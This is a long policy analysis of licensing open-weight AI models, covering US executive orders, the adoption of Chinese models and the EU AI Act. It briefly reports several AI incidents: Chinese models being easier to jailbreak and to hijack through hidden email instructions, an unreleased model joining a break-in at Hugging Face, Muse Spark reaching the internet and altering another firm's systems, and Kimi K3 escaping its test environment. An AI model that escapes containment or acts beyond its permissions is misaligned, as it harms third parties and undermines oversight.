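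*US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models* (MacCarthy, 2026) makes the fullest argument for using these intermediaries. Mark MacCarthy, who teaches technology policy at Georgetown University, opposes a general ban on open models, foreign or domestic. He wants open and closed models to undergo the same safety review and the government to ban any that fail. Most people get weights from a site like Hugging Face or run them on servers owned by Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law.

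A ban would leave some copies of the models in circulation, but MacCarthy thinks it would push them into the underground markets where stolen credit cards are sold, and that ordinary companies would avoid them. He points out that governments outlaw guns and child sexual abuse material even though some offenders will always obtain them.

MacCarthy quotes Tony Peng, a reporter who covers AI, who takes the opposite view. Copies of published weights spread around the world within minutes, so an American ban would stop legitimate companies and researchers while criminals abroad kept downloading. They could get the weights without Hugging Face through file-sharing networks such as BitTorrent, which have no central site to close because downloaders pass pieces of the file to one another. The French company Mistral published its first model this way in 2023.

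MacCarthy is right that a ban can work without being perfect. His comparison with guns is less helpful, because a smuggled file, unlike a gun, can be copied for everyone who wants it. Abuse images are a closer comparison because they are also files, and police and hosting companies have made them riskier to obtain without eliminating them.

How well the ban works depends on whom the government wants to stop. It would almost certainly stop Airbnb, and it might stop an amateur who lacks the patience to find a hidden copy and rent 20 chips under a false name. It would do little to stop a foreign intelligence service or a skilled criminal group. The case for licensing rests on the risk of catastrophe, which a few determined people could cause, so the ban is weakest against some of the users its supporters fear most.

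MacCarthy accepts that much of the problem lies outside American jurisdiction. He proposes cooperating with China on narrow dangers, such as biological weapons and loss of human control, and thinks that making safety tests a condition of selling to Americans would give Washington bargaining power. That may work on a company that wants American revenue. But Moonshot could decide that the tests are not worth the trouble and leave its weights online for anyone to download.

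Peng's objection also supports a premise of the case for licensing, that remedies after release come too late. That is a reason to require permission before models developed in the United States are released, but only Beijing can impose that requirement on models developed in China.

### How many users have switched

Adoption figures can show whether users are willing to choose Chinese weights, though the answer depends heavily on what researchers count. They cannot show how many people a licence would drive away, because no licence was in force while Chinese models gained users.

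DeepSeek's app reached the top of Apple's US chart of free apps in late January 2025. The app was a hosted service, so its popularity is weak evidence of who was using the model's weights.

Researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and Hugging Face counted model downloads from Hugging Face. In the year to August 2025, Chinese developers' models accounted for about 17 percent of downloads and American developers' models for about 16 percent. Downloads are a rough measure of use, because an automated system may download the same file hundreds of times and a company may download it once to serve a million customers.

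OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes its customers' requests to many models, worked with Andreessen Horowitz to study how much text each model processed. They found that the share processed by Chinese open models rose from about 1 percent in one week of late 2024 to nearly 30 percent in some weeks of 2025, and averaged 13 percent over the year. The figures reflect actual use, but OpenRouter attracts people who like to compare models and can switch between them with a line of code. The figures also exclude companies that run models on their own machines.

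Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed about 500 American business decision-makers in late 2025 and estimated that Chinese open models made up only about 1 percent of businesses' use of language models through paid interfaces. Menlo had a financial interest in the success of closed models, but the result is believable because large companies change suppliers slowly and many worry about using Chinese software.

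The two House committees instead began in April 2026 to examine where the models came from, how developers had trained them and how companies acquired them, according to the House Select Committee on China's *China is Trying to Get U.S. Companies Addicted to Chinese AI Models* (2026). They requested documents and briefings from Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. Smalley's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026) reports that the three used Chinese models for customer assistance, programming and taking inventory.

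The committees concluded that Chinese models were already widely used across the American economy but that much of this use was hard to track. Three companies known to use the models chose them for their price, the freedom to adapt them, and performance close to that of the best closed models. These examples don't show how many businesses use Chinese models.

The price advantage comes partly from openness. Any firm with servers can offer a published model, and the Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) argues that competition among these hosts pushes the price towards the cost of computing. The brief also blames irregular American open releases. A business that builds on an American open model cannot tell whether another will follow, while Chinese companies keep publishing them.

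Even without a licensing regime, American companies lost users to Chinese open models, largely because they had chosen to keep their best weights private. Licensing would have added to that loss. A 90-day review before publication would have put Amazon's Ergo 265 days behind the closed models instead of 175, and some of its users would presumably have chosen Kimi. Customers who already paid for Claude or GPT would not have noticed the delay. The larger danger is that Amazon or Meta would decide that open release was no longer worth the effort. Adoption figures cannot measure that risk because they come from a period without licensing.

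### What the switch would cost

Politicians tend to speak of at least four different harms from Chinese models as if they were one, and not all of them follow from a switch to those models.

An American developer loses revenue when a customer moves to Moonshot's Kimi, a Chinese model, but the customer saves money. If the customer runs Kimi on Amazon's servers, an American company still earns the hosting fee, and Moonshot may earn nothing. The United States as a whole might gain in the short run. The argument that it loses overall depends on American developers later being unable to pay for research because cheaper Chinese models have taken their customers.

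The committees compare dependence on Chinese models with dependence on equipment from the telecommunications companies Huawei and ZTE. Small American carriers bought that equipment because it was cheap and worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The committees fear that models would be even harder to remove, because people adapt and rename them, and replacing one can take months.

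The comparison leaves out that nobody can take back open weights once they are released. This worries supporters of licensing, but here it protects the buyer. If Beijing banned exports, DoorDash could keep running its copy. It would lose access to later versions, and its copy would gradually fall behind, but it would have time to find another model. A company that uses a closed model through a Chinese service has no such protection.

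Security flaws are a stronger reason for concern. According to the Manhattan Institute, independent tests found Chinese models far easier than American ones to jailbreak (persuade to ignore their safeguards) and to hijack, for example by hiding an instruction in an email to take control of an AI assistant. Several also wrote less secure code depending on who the user was. Running the weights in an American data centre keeps customers' data out of China but does not fix these flaws. The committees warn that ordinary evaluations may miss some of these differences. Still, a government can address such flaws by testing models and keeping unsafe ones out of banks and power stations, whatever it decides about licensing American developers.

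Criminals in other countries can use Chinese models even if no American company switches to them. The committees cite break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October 2026. According to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese open-source tool for testing network security, powered by a DeepSeek model. An American licence could not have prevented that, though it is unclear from the reports whether the attacker would have failed with a different model.

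The committees also report that an American developer found Zhipu's newest model able to build complete cyberattacks at a level comparable to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release five months earlier. Anyone could remove the Zhipu model's safeguards with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. The committees conclude that Chinese models are no longer safely six months behind in hacking. But according to Hedlin, Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in July that the lag was four to seven months, and five months is within that range. The evidence suggests that Chinese models still follow after the usual lag, but now with much more dangerous abilities.

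These dangers support different policies. If the main fear is misuse by foreigners, an American licence does little about Chinese weights, but dropping it would not help. If the main fear is dependence, delaying American open models does harm, and a government that licensed them would have good reason to keep reviews short and perhaps pay for American alternatives.

### Washington after Kimi K3

The launch of Kimi K3 made these questions urgent in July 2026. The White House accused Chinese developers of distilling American systems, and officials suggested that sanctions, export controls or other restrictions were coming. This prompted that month's industry letters.

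The government did not impose the threatened restrictions that summer. Zhou found in mid-October that it had not added any Chinese open-weight developer to the Entity List over distillation or issued a comprehensive policy on it. David Sacks suggested that companies' own defences might make government intervention less necessary.

The campaign may also have influenced the rules for American models. MacCarthy wrote in August that the administration's voluntary safety review apparently excluded open-weight models, and that this seemed to be partly a result of the lobbying by Nvidia and the start-ups. The framework is secret, so outsiders can't confirm either point. If he is right, a dispute about Chinese models helped exempt American ones from even a voluntary check. That would be the clearest sign that the competition argument affected policy, although exempting open models from a voluntary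 review is a much smaller effect than defeating a licensing law.

Representative Gabe Evans, a Colorado Republican, meanwhile introduced a bill in Congress to promote American open models, the Open-Source AI Leadership Act (H.R. 10152), on 27 August (PolicySoup, *H.R. 10152*, 2026). It would direct the Commerce Department to find out what prevents people from using these models and help remove the obstacles. The department would also assess foreign adversaries' models for risks such as data theft, censorship and help with biological weapons, then publish a comparison of their cost, performance and adoption with those of American models (Rep. Gabe Evans, 2026).

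The bill would not require permission to publish or use a model. It defines "qualified" open models by the nationality of the people who develop and release them. A dangerous American model could therefore count as one the government should promote, while the required risk assessments focus on foreign models.

H.R. 10152 moved quickly at first. A House subcommittee considered it on 1 September, five days after its introduction, alongside bills on ticket bots and nitrous oxide (House Energy and Commerce Committee Democrats, *Markup of 12 Bills, Subcommittee on Commerce, Manufacturing, and Trade*, 2026). The subcommittee approved it and sent it to the full committee, which is the latest step on record. *Geopolitics can't give US the AI open-source ecosystem it seeks* (2026), from the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, described the vote as an advance by "the US Congress" and as evidence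 of American anxiety, although only one subcommittee had voted. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported on 17 September that none of the 11 bills in the title had reached the House floor. Unless Congress passes H.R. 10152 before the session ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Limits on Chinese models

The other measures try to keep Chinese models away from particular users, above all the government itself:

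| Measure | Whom it restricts | Models covered | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley's decoupling bill (January 2025) | Anyone importing AI technology into the United States | All Chinese AI | Sent to committee |
| Department of Homeland Security order (October 2026) | Federal civilian agencies | DeepSeek | Order issued |
| No Adversarial AI Act | Federal agencies | AI from all foreign adversaries | Bill, not enacted |
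| China FIREWALL Act, H.R. 10670 (October 2026) | Federal agencies and, in effect, their software suppliers | AI from "foreign entities of concern", and software built on it | Introduced on 1 October |
| Section 1651 of the Senate's defence bill | Department of Defense | Models associated with ten Chinese companies, and models derived from them | Proposal, not law by mid-October |

The order on DeepSeek is the only measure here known to have taken effect. Representative John Moolenaar, who chairs the House Select Committee on China, welcomed it in the committee's *DHS Blocks China-Based DeepSeek From Federal IT Systems* (2026) and said his No Adversarial AI Act would extend the ban to all foreign adversaries' models. In November the two House committees recommended barring Chinese models from federal contract work and from sensitive functions in critical infrastructure.

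None of these measures is a licensing regime. They restrict Chinese models regardless of how dangerous the models are, and they do not cover American ones. Most restrict buyers, so developers can still release new models without permission. Hawley's bill would have covered ordinary downloads, but it would have banned them outright, without creating an office to review and approve models.

The House committees' recommendations could provide much of what a licensing regime would need to enforce its decisions. The committees want companies to keep an AI bill of materials, which lists the models inside a product. An agency that had banned an unlicensed model could use these lists to find the products that contain it. The committees also recommend a standard for recording where models come from and systematic evaluation of Chinese models. Those evaluations would leave the government with testers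 who have experience with open-weight models.

Section 1651 covers any model whose weights or training outputs derive substantially from a restricted one, whether through fine-tuning, distillation, quantisation or merging. A licensing law would need a similar definition to stop someone from making a small change to a forbidden model and uploading it as new. The definition would be harder to apply than to write, because not all derived models are easy to recognise. An expert may notice the similarity between two related sets of weights, but a distilled model can have a completely different structure from the one it learned from, so investigators might need its developer's training records.

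All these tools would take effect after a model was public. A licensing office would also need to receive and test weights before publication, and have the legal power to refuse their release. The Manhattan Institute's plan includes a voluntary check before release. American laboratories want protection from antitrust law so that they can cooperate against distillation. The plan would grant it if they released capable open-weight models on a regular schedule, each after passing an independent risk evaluation. A laboratory that did not want the protection could publish without the evaluation, or not publish at all.

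## Executive orders in the United States, from Biden's to Trump's

Congress passed no licensing law for frontier models between 2023 and 2026, so presidents made most federal decisions about them. An executive order is a written instruction from the president to federal agencies. It can tell an agency how to use powers that Congress has granted, commission a study, or set conditions on what the government buys. It cannot impose a duty on private companies unless the Constitution or a statute gives the president the power to do so. In the leading case, from 1952, the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman had no authority to order his commerce secretary to take over the country's steel mills to avert a strike.

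A president who wanted to control the release of AI models therefore had to rely on an older law. Biden used a 1950 law on military production, and Trump's Commerce Department turned to export law. Congress had not written either law with model weights in mind, and each gave the government only part of what a licensing office would need.

Orders are also easy to undo, since a new president can revoke them with a signature. Formal regulations last longer, because an agency usually has to publish a proposal and consider comments before it repeals one. Few of the AI measures of these years became formal regulations.

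### Biden's order of October 2023

Executive Order 14110 relied on the Defense Production Act, which Congress passed during the Korean War to secure military supplies. The act lets the president demand information from companies. Anyone who wilfully refuses faces a fine of up to $10,000 or a year in prison.

Biden told the Commerce Department to use this power on companies that were developing, or intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a large general-purpose model that could seriously threaten security or public health. Each company had to report:

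- its training plans, and how it protected the training from sophisticated attackers;
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how it guarded them;
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to make a model do harm.

Until the department wrote its own definition, the duties applied to models that took more than 10^26 operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data consisted mainly of biological sequences such as DNA. Owners also had to report any computing cluster that sat in one data centre, had connections faster than 100 gigabits per second and could in theory perform 10^20 operations per second, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about twelve days. Another section called for rules requiring cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models.

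The reporting requirements were not a licensing regime, because a company that reported an alarming test result could still release the model. The Defense Production Act's power to collect information would not have let the government block a release, so Biden could not have required companies to seek approval just by rewording the order.

The order dealt with open weights separately, giving the commerce secretary 270 days to consult the public on their risks and benefits and recommend policies. This led to the NTIA report that advised against restrictions for the time being. In the meantime, the best American open models were trained with less computation than the reporting threshold. Meta reported using about 3.8 × 10^25 operations to train its largest Llama 3.1 model, less than 40 percent of the threshold.

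### What the revocation removed

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He had promised the repeal during his campaign, so it cannot have been a response to R1, the Chinese model that DeepSeek published the same day.

American developers were equally free to publish weights before and after Trump revoked Biden's executive order on 20 January 2025. The revocation ended a duty to inform the government. It also undercut a regulation that the Commerce Department had proposed in September 2024 but had not finished when Biden left office. That regulation would have required quarterly reports. The Defense Production Act stayed in force, and Trump could have demanded the same reports under it.

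The government did lose some advance information about which companies were training very large models and what their tests had found. That information helps officials decide whether to ask Congress for a licensing regime. Some testing continued under separate agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI, which gave the government's standards institute access to major new models before and after release. But as the Congressional Research Service points out, the agreements left out other frontier developers and did not provide for public transparency.

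Three days after the revocation, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which made it federal policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" (text reproduced by Counsel Stack). The order required his advisers to write an action plan within 180 days and to review what agencies had done under Biden's order.

### An export licence with an exemption for published weights

The Biden administration came closest to licensing model weights in its last week, when the Commerce Department published an export rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion on 15 January 2025. Most of the rule concerned advanced chips, but it also created the first American export control on model weights. A company would have needed a licence to send the weights of a closed model abroad if the model took more than 10^26 operations to train, with exceptions for companies based in the United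 States and close allies.

The rule did not apply to published weights, because the department judged that the benefits of open models outweighed their risks at the time. The rule also exempted closed models less powerful than the best open one, since a foreign buyer could download an equivalent open model.

Export law already contained the principle behind this exemption. American regulations generally do not cover technology or software that anyone can obtain without restriction, because a government gains little by controlling the export of something already public. Applied to new weights, this principle has the odd result that a company might need permission to send a file to one foreign customer but not to post it for the whole world. Officials who fear what a foreign government could do with a model should worry more about the public posting.

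Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May Trump's Commerce Department announced that it would rescind the rule and told its staff not to enforce it. The department objected mainly that the rule burdened American companies and offended dozens of countries whose supply of chips it would have limited. The withdrawal is therefore poor evidence of anyone's view on weights, and it changed nothing for developers who wanted to publish them.

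### The Action Plan

The *2025 AI Action Plan*, which Trump's advisers delivered in July 2025, has a section on encouraging open-source and open-weight AI. The reasons were partly commercial, since start-ups can build on an open model without depending on a closed supplier, and businesses and agencies can keep sensitive data on their own machines. The strategic reason was that open models might become the standard in parts of business and research around the world, and if they did, the administration wanted them to be American.

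The plan left the choice between an open and a closed release "fundamentally up to the developer", which comes close to rejecting licensing. It recommended giving researchers and start-ups better access to computing power. It also called for NTIA, which had considered restrictions on open weights a year earlier, to help small and medium-sized businesses adopt open-weight models.

The administration kept this position for the next year. The Wilson Center's *America’s AI Action Plan After One Year* describes how the case for open models came to include sovereignty, privacy and customisation. A foreign government may not want to depend on a service an American company can switch off, but it might accept an American model it can run itself. In January 2026 Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, told a House committee that the plan's main aims were to remove barriers to innovation,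 secure energy and export American technology. Open models suited the aims on innovation and exports.

An action plan isn't law, and Trump could have dropped this one at any time. But it shows that a full year before Nvidia and others campaigned for open weights, his administration had its own reasons not to regulate them.

### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its new model, Mythos, was exceptionally good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to a law firm's note published by Mondaq, the arrival of such models prompted a notable change of course by the Trump administration, which had revoked Biden's order on its first day and resisted most later proposals for regulation.

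In May Trump called off a signing ceremony for the order a few hours before it was due to start. He said that he disliked parts of the order and that it "could have been a blocker" to the American lead over China, according to The Washington Times (2026). Elon Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and David Sacks opposed the draft and OpenAI supported it, according to press reports. Companies reportedly worried that the draft's 90 days of early access would delay their products and might stop them from sharing models with allied governments that ran their own tests. Less than two weeks after calling off the ceremony, Trump signed a version that reduced the period to 30 days.

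Section 3(c) of that order is the passage that disclaims licensing. It covers the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, so it plainly includes publishing weights. But the text in the Federal Register gives developers less protection than a quick reading suggests:

- The disclaimer applies only to section 3, which sets up the classified hacking benchmark and the voluntary framework. It does not limit what agencies do under other laws.
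- Section 5(a) preserves every power that a statute already gives an agency.
- Section 5(c) prevents anyone from enforcing the order in court, so a developer could not sue the government for breaking the promise in section 3(c).

The 30-day period also runs until a model goes to "other trusted partners", such as companies that operate critical infrastructure. The order does not limit how long the public might wait after that.

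### The export controls of 12 June

Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that led Anthropic to switch off Mythos and Fable for everyone. The controls did not legally contradict the order, because section 5(a) had left the department's export powers intact. The Center for American Progress nevertheless calls them a stark contradiction, and developers had good reason to feel misled. Trump had just offered them a voluntary arrangement, and his administration then took a leading company's best models off the market.

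The controls worked like a stop order because they hit models that the public was already using. They did not keep Fable off the market for long. In August, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) compared the list prices of open models with that of Fable 5, which it treated as a deployed system.

The Center's article describes how the controls began but not how they ended, which leaves a gap in its argument that the government had taken charge of releases. If the department required Anthropic to alter the models or pass a test before lifting the controls, officials made something like a licensing decision, but if they simply dropped the matter, the episode was closer to a warning.

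Another explanation for the controls is the administration's feud with Anthropic. Since February the Defense Department had been fighting in court to label the company a "supply chain risk". On this reading, the controls reflect hostility to one company more than a policy for all developers. The Center accepts that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but cites the feud as a reason not to trust the administration with such power. Even if the feud explains the controls, other companies had just as much reason to be frightened. They had seen that the Commerce Department could stop a hosted American model within a day, and they could not be sure that only Anthropic was at risk.

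### Twelve days for GPT-5.6

On 26 June, OpenAI limited the launch of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Sam Altman called this "bad news" and said OpenAI had planned to open access to everyone that day. The company waited twelve days for clearance.

That is much shorter than the 90-day review in Senator Romney's bill. Under the bill, however, OpenAI would have known the deadline, received reasons for a refusal and had a right of appeal. In June 2026 it had no published standard to meet and could not know whether it would wait twelve days or six months. Informal control can be less burdensome than a licence in a particular case but harder for a company to plan around.

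### The framework of August 2026

Officials had until 1 August to design the voluntary framework. In Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026), a White House official said they had met the deadline but would not describe the contents. On 4 August the administration went through the framework with selected companies. Most of what outsiders know comes from people who were briefed.

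According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework covers closed-source models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose risks to national security. The last two criteria have no clear definition. During the 30-day review, the model would be kept in a high-security environment, with detailed logs of who used it and limits on access by the developer's employees. Officials from several agencies would share the work, with no single office in charge.

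Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, adds that officials wanted models as close to launch as possible. This makes the test more realistic, but it also puts the review at the point when a delay would hurt the developer most. The limits on employees could also matter for safety, because companies use their own models for months before release, and an unreleased OpenAI model had taken part in the July break-in at Hugging Face.

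The framework excludes open models by defining a covered model as closed-source. This definition is a problem because every model is closed before release, so whether a new model is covered must depend on what its developer plans to do with it. The framework also contains a clause against reading it as a restriction on open models that have already been released. That clause would not by itself rule out a licence, because a licence applies before release.

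For example, Meta offered Muse Spark 1.1 as a closed model in July 2026 and planned to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. During a security test, version 1.1 had reached the internet because of a contractor's mistake and altered another company's systems. MacCarthy sees no sense in testing 1.2 less strictly than 1.1 just because Meta intends to publish its weights.

Mitchell (2026) reported in *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* that officials had told industry representatives they were considering ending the exclusion of open-weight models from the framework. Nolan found that some open developers feared the exclusion would lead customers to prefer closed models that the government appeared to have approved, and that companies working with open weights did not know whether they could submit a model if they wanted to.

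The secrecy made such questions hard to answer. Sam Hammond of the Foundation for American Innovation filed a freedom-of-information request for the text, arguing that the agencies involved had no privilege to withhold it.

### The SI Force

On 29 September Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026). The same day, he signed an accord with the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia, OpenAI's president and Elon Musk. The companies agreed to maintain internal controls, hire an independent auditor to check them and set up a board committee to read the auditor's reports.

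Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). It has no penalties, and Microsoft and Amazon declined to sign. The accord states that turning its steps into law might make sense over time. Even if Congress did so, the law would require audits but would not have an official decide on releases.

A new body, the Super Intelligence Force, coordinates the government's side. Trump announced it on 4 October, saying its purpose was to keep America in the lead and protect the interests of all Americans (ABC News, *President Donald Trump announces creation of 'Super Intelligence Force' AI task force*, 2026). Its four leaders are Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton, Federal Trade Commission chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael, and the government's personnel director,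 Scott Kupor.

The force has no statutory authority and no budget (Stan, 2026, *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*). It can't block a release, but its leaders hold real powers in their other jobs. Ferguson's commission, for instance, was already investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, so a company might find it hard to treat a request from him as voluntary.

The task force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period that ends in mid-February 2027. It asked the president's council of science advisers for a report on three areas of risk: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and "model control and accountability" (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*). The inclusion of biosecurity matters because Executive Order 14409 had based its threshold on hacking ability alone.

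Open weights could return to the agenda through the White House AI task force. *CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Vinh Nguyen of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, listed the security of open weights among the priorities for the task force. It also reports that Clayton may let industry leaders set up a self-regulatory organisation to write safety standards. Clayton knows this arrangement well because he once chaired the agency that supervises Wall Street, where a private body licenses stockbrokers. That body has power because a statute obliges brokers to join it. Without such a statute, an AI developer that disliked the industry's standards could stay out and publish its weights anyway.

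Any serious system of review would also need testers whom developers trust to be impartial. As of November, officials at the Commerce Department's testing centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *Staff at U.S. center for AI safety are reporting* (2026). This raised concerns about the centre's independence. If developers fear political favouritism, they will be less willing to hand over unreleased models or to believe the results of tests on their rivals' models.

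### Four tests for a de facto licence

The Center for American Progress argues that the measures taken in 2026 together amount to a licensing regime, though it concedes that none of them created one alone. It is clearer to apply the four tests for a licensing regime to each measure separately, including the two from Biden's presidency.

| Measure | Binding? | Permission before release? | Reaches published weights? | In force in December 2026? |
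|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports under order 14110 | Yes | No | Open developers above the threshold had to report, but could publish | No, revoked January 2025 |
| Export rule of January 2025 | Yes | For exports of closed weights | No, exempt | No, dropped in May 2025 |
| Export controls on Anthropic, June 2026 | Yes, for one company | No, imposed on models already released | No | Fable 5 was back on sale by August |
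| Request to delay GPT-5.6 | No | Yes, in practice | No | Ended on 8 July 2026 |
| August framework | No | No, access for up to 30 days | Reportedly excludes open models | Yes, as a voluntary arrangement |

No measure passes all four tests. Even combined, the measures don't pass them for open-weight models, because none required permission to publish a model, so the Center's claim does not hold for those models.

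The "de facto licensing" label fits closed models better. "De facto" means that no law requires permission, so the label can apply even though the framework is voluntary. It applies if developers wait for the government's approval, and OpenAI did. MacCarthy agrees with the Center that the framework is voluntary in name only, because any company that refuses faces the threat of export controls. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, agrees too. He told Nolan that the administration was concocting a "behind-closed-doors de facto licensing regime" more arbitrary than anything under Biden.

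It is harder to establish whether this is a system or a couple of episodes. The Center infers that OpenAI complied because it had seen what happened to Anthropic. That is plausible, but OpenAI had reportedly supported the June order and may have been willing to cooperate anyway. The best evidence against the Center's view would be a developer that released a covered model without submitting it and faced no consequences. Outsiders could not recognise such a case while the framework stays secret, because they do not know which models it covers.

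The Center wants Congress to let the executive temporarily restrict a model's release, subject to disclosure and review by the courts. It would apply the same safeguards to restrictions on open-weight models.

### Why open models stayed outside

Part of the explanation is that closed models posed the new danger first. Mythos was closed, and in June 2026 the best open models scored far below the best closed ones. This explains the government's targets in June, but not the exclusion in August. By then Moonshot had published Kimi K3, which scored within three points of the leading model. And if open models had been too weak to matter, the requirement for state-of-the-art capabilities would have excluded them without a special exemption.

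The available tools also suited closed models better. Officials could ask OpenAI to start with a few customers and add more later, but a developer releasing weights can't offer a similar limited preview unless it first runs the model as a hosted service. Export law is also hard to apply to open weights because it exempts published material. A voluntary review is still possible, since an American developer could give the government access to its weights for 30 days before publishing them.

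Chinese developers were unlikely to volunteer for the framework. In Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer of the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy said it "was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen", another Chinese model. In 2025 the administration had considered an order that would have let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches. Hoefer's point explains why the framework could not reach Moonshot, but it does not apply to Meta and Amazon, which are American companies that want the government's goodwill as much as OpenAI does.

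Politics is the better explanation for American open developers, because a review that delayed their models while Chinese ones were released freely would have worked against the Action Plan. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seemed more afraid of a closed AI oligopoly than of Chinese competition.

Lobbying probably helped. Nvidia's staff took part in the August meetings, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026), and Jensen Huang had met Trump and two cabinet secretaries the week before. The timing fits MacCarthy's view that the industry campaign had an effect, but no earlier draft that included open models has come to light to show that the campaign changed the text. The administration may have needed little persuading, since it had promised in 2025 to leave the decision to developers.

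Whatever its cause, the exclusion of open models is hard to defend as a safety policy. The hacking incidents of that summer had increased the pressure for reviews, and open models can misbehave in the same way. According to MacCarthy, security researchers reported that the open model Kimi K3 had also escaped its test environment, though it did not break into anyone else's systems. Yet the government reportedly asked for early access only to closed models, which it could still have had switched off after release.

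## Rules short of a licence in the European Union, Britain and China

Presidential orders and an inactive Congress can explain only the American case. The European Union passed a binding law on general-purpose models, Britain's government has had a large parliamentary majority since 2024, and China already makes companies wait for approval before they offer a chatbot to the public. By December 2026 none of them required permission to publish weights, though a Chinese draft comes close. Their main rules fare as follows on the four tests for a licensing regime:

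| Rule | Binding? | Permission before release? | Reaches published weights? | In force in December 2026? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU duties on general-purpose models | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| British testing agreements | No | No | Only if a developer offers its model | Yes, as voluntary arrangements |
| Chinese registration of public AI services | Yes | Yes, in practice | No | Yes |
| Chinese draft export catalogue | Yes, if adopted | On paper, but approval of open releases would be automatic | Yes | No, still a draft |
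| Chinese interim export registration | Yes | No | Apparently | Yes, since 16 October 2026 |

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, puts safety duties on developers of very large models but does not require approval before release. Japan's AI law of 2025 relies on cooperation and has no penalties.

### How open models won their European exemption

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, with no rules for general-purpose models. The European Parliament added some in June 2023. Under these, a developer would have had to assess and reduce foreseeable risks, involve independent experts and enter the model in an EU database before releasing it. Parliament exempted most open-source AI components from the Act but applied these duties to open models in full.

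Open-source groups objected within weeks, and in July 2023 Hugging Face, the code-sharing site GitHub, Creative Commons and several research groups published a joint paper. They asked for duties in proportion to a developer's role, and for a clear statement that posting work in a public repository does not count as putting a product on the market. They did not get that statement for models, because the final Act treats a direct download as one way of placing a model on the market.

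National governments had more leverage, because the Act could not pass without most of them. France had a promising developer in Mistral, which had published its first weights in September 2023, and Germany had a start-up called Aleph Alpha. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, advised Mistral and campaigned against strict rules. That November, France, Germany and Italy circulated a paper opposing binding rules for these models. They wanted developers to publish model cards and follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties.

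The negotiators reached a deal on 8 December. It imposed some duties on all general-purpose models and more on the largest, and it exempted open models from part of the paperwork unless they were among the largest. The differences between this text and Parliament's show that the pressure worked.

But it did not defeat a licence, because no draft contained one for general-purpose models. Even Parliament's version let developers judge their own compliance. The Commission's starting point better explains the missing licence. It modelled the AI Act on European product-safety rules, under which the makers of toys or machines usually check their own products, declare that they comply and answer to inspectors afterwards. The EU licenses some products, above all medicines, so it could have required permission for AI too.

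Foreign competition also mattered in Europe, but in 2023 the feared rivals were American. French politicians worried that Europe would burden Mistral before it could catch up with OpenAI. In February 2024, two weeks before Parliament's final vote, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft and a new flagship model whose weights it kept private. Some members of Parliament complained that an argument about European independence had helped an American company. Mistral's objections may still have been sincere, but its later choice shows that legislators may learn little from a company's support for openness about whether its next product will be open.

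### The duties that remain

Developers of smaller open models still have two main duties. They must adopt a policy for complying with EU copyright law and publish a summary of the content they used for training. Unlike developers of closed models, they don't have to keep technical documentation for regulators or write a guide for companies that build on their models.

The exemption does not cover every open-weight model. Under guidelines that the Commission issued in July 2025, a licence does not qualify if it forbids commercial use or requires users above a certain size to seek separate terms. Meta's Llama licence therefore does not qualify. Moonshot's licence for Kimi K3 probably doesn't either, because it sets special terms for high-revenue resellers. Anyone can download these models, but their developers must provide the same documents as developers of closed models.

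At 10^25 training operations the exemption ends whatever the licence. This is a tenth of the figure in Biden's order and in California's bills, so Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model falls below the American thresholds and above the European one. The Commission can also designate a less compute-intensive model if it judges the model's capabilities to be equivalent. The developer of a model with systemic risk must:

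- notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold, or of learning that the model will reach it;
- evaluate the model, including by deliberately trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- report serious incidents;
- protect the model and its hardware against attackers.

Some of these duties fit open weights badly. Protecting the weights from theft matters only until the developer publishes them. Reducing risk is also harder for open models, and a developer that can't make its model safe enough may conclude that it can't lawfully publish the weights, as it might have under California's SB 1047.

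A code of practice, also from July 2025, fills in the details for companies that choose to sign it. Signatories commit to releasing a model only if they find the remaining risk acceptable, and they send a safety report to the Commission's AI Office. The office can criticise the report, but the company does not need its approval to release the model. Meta refused to sign, which left it free to show compliance in some other way.

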